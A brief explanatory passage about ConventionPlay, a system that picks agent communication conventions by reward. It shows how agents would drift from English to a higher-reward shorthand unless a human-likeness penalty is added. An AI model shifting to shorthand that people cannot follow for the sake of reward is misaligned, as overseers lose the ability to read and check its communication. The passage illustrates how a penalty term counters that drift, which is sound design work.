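Choosing conventions by reward helps the designers only if the reward includes what they want. ConventionPlay chooses conventions by their reward, so before the designers added their bonus, it would have led agents from English, with a reward of 7, to shorthand, with a reward of 9. A penalty for behaviour unlike that of humans, with λ = 0.5, would reduce the value of shorthand to 6.5, and the same agent would then lead its partners back to English.
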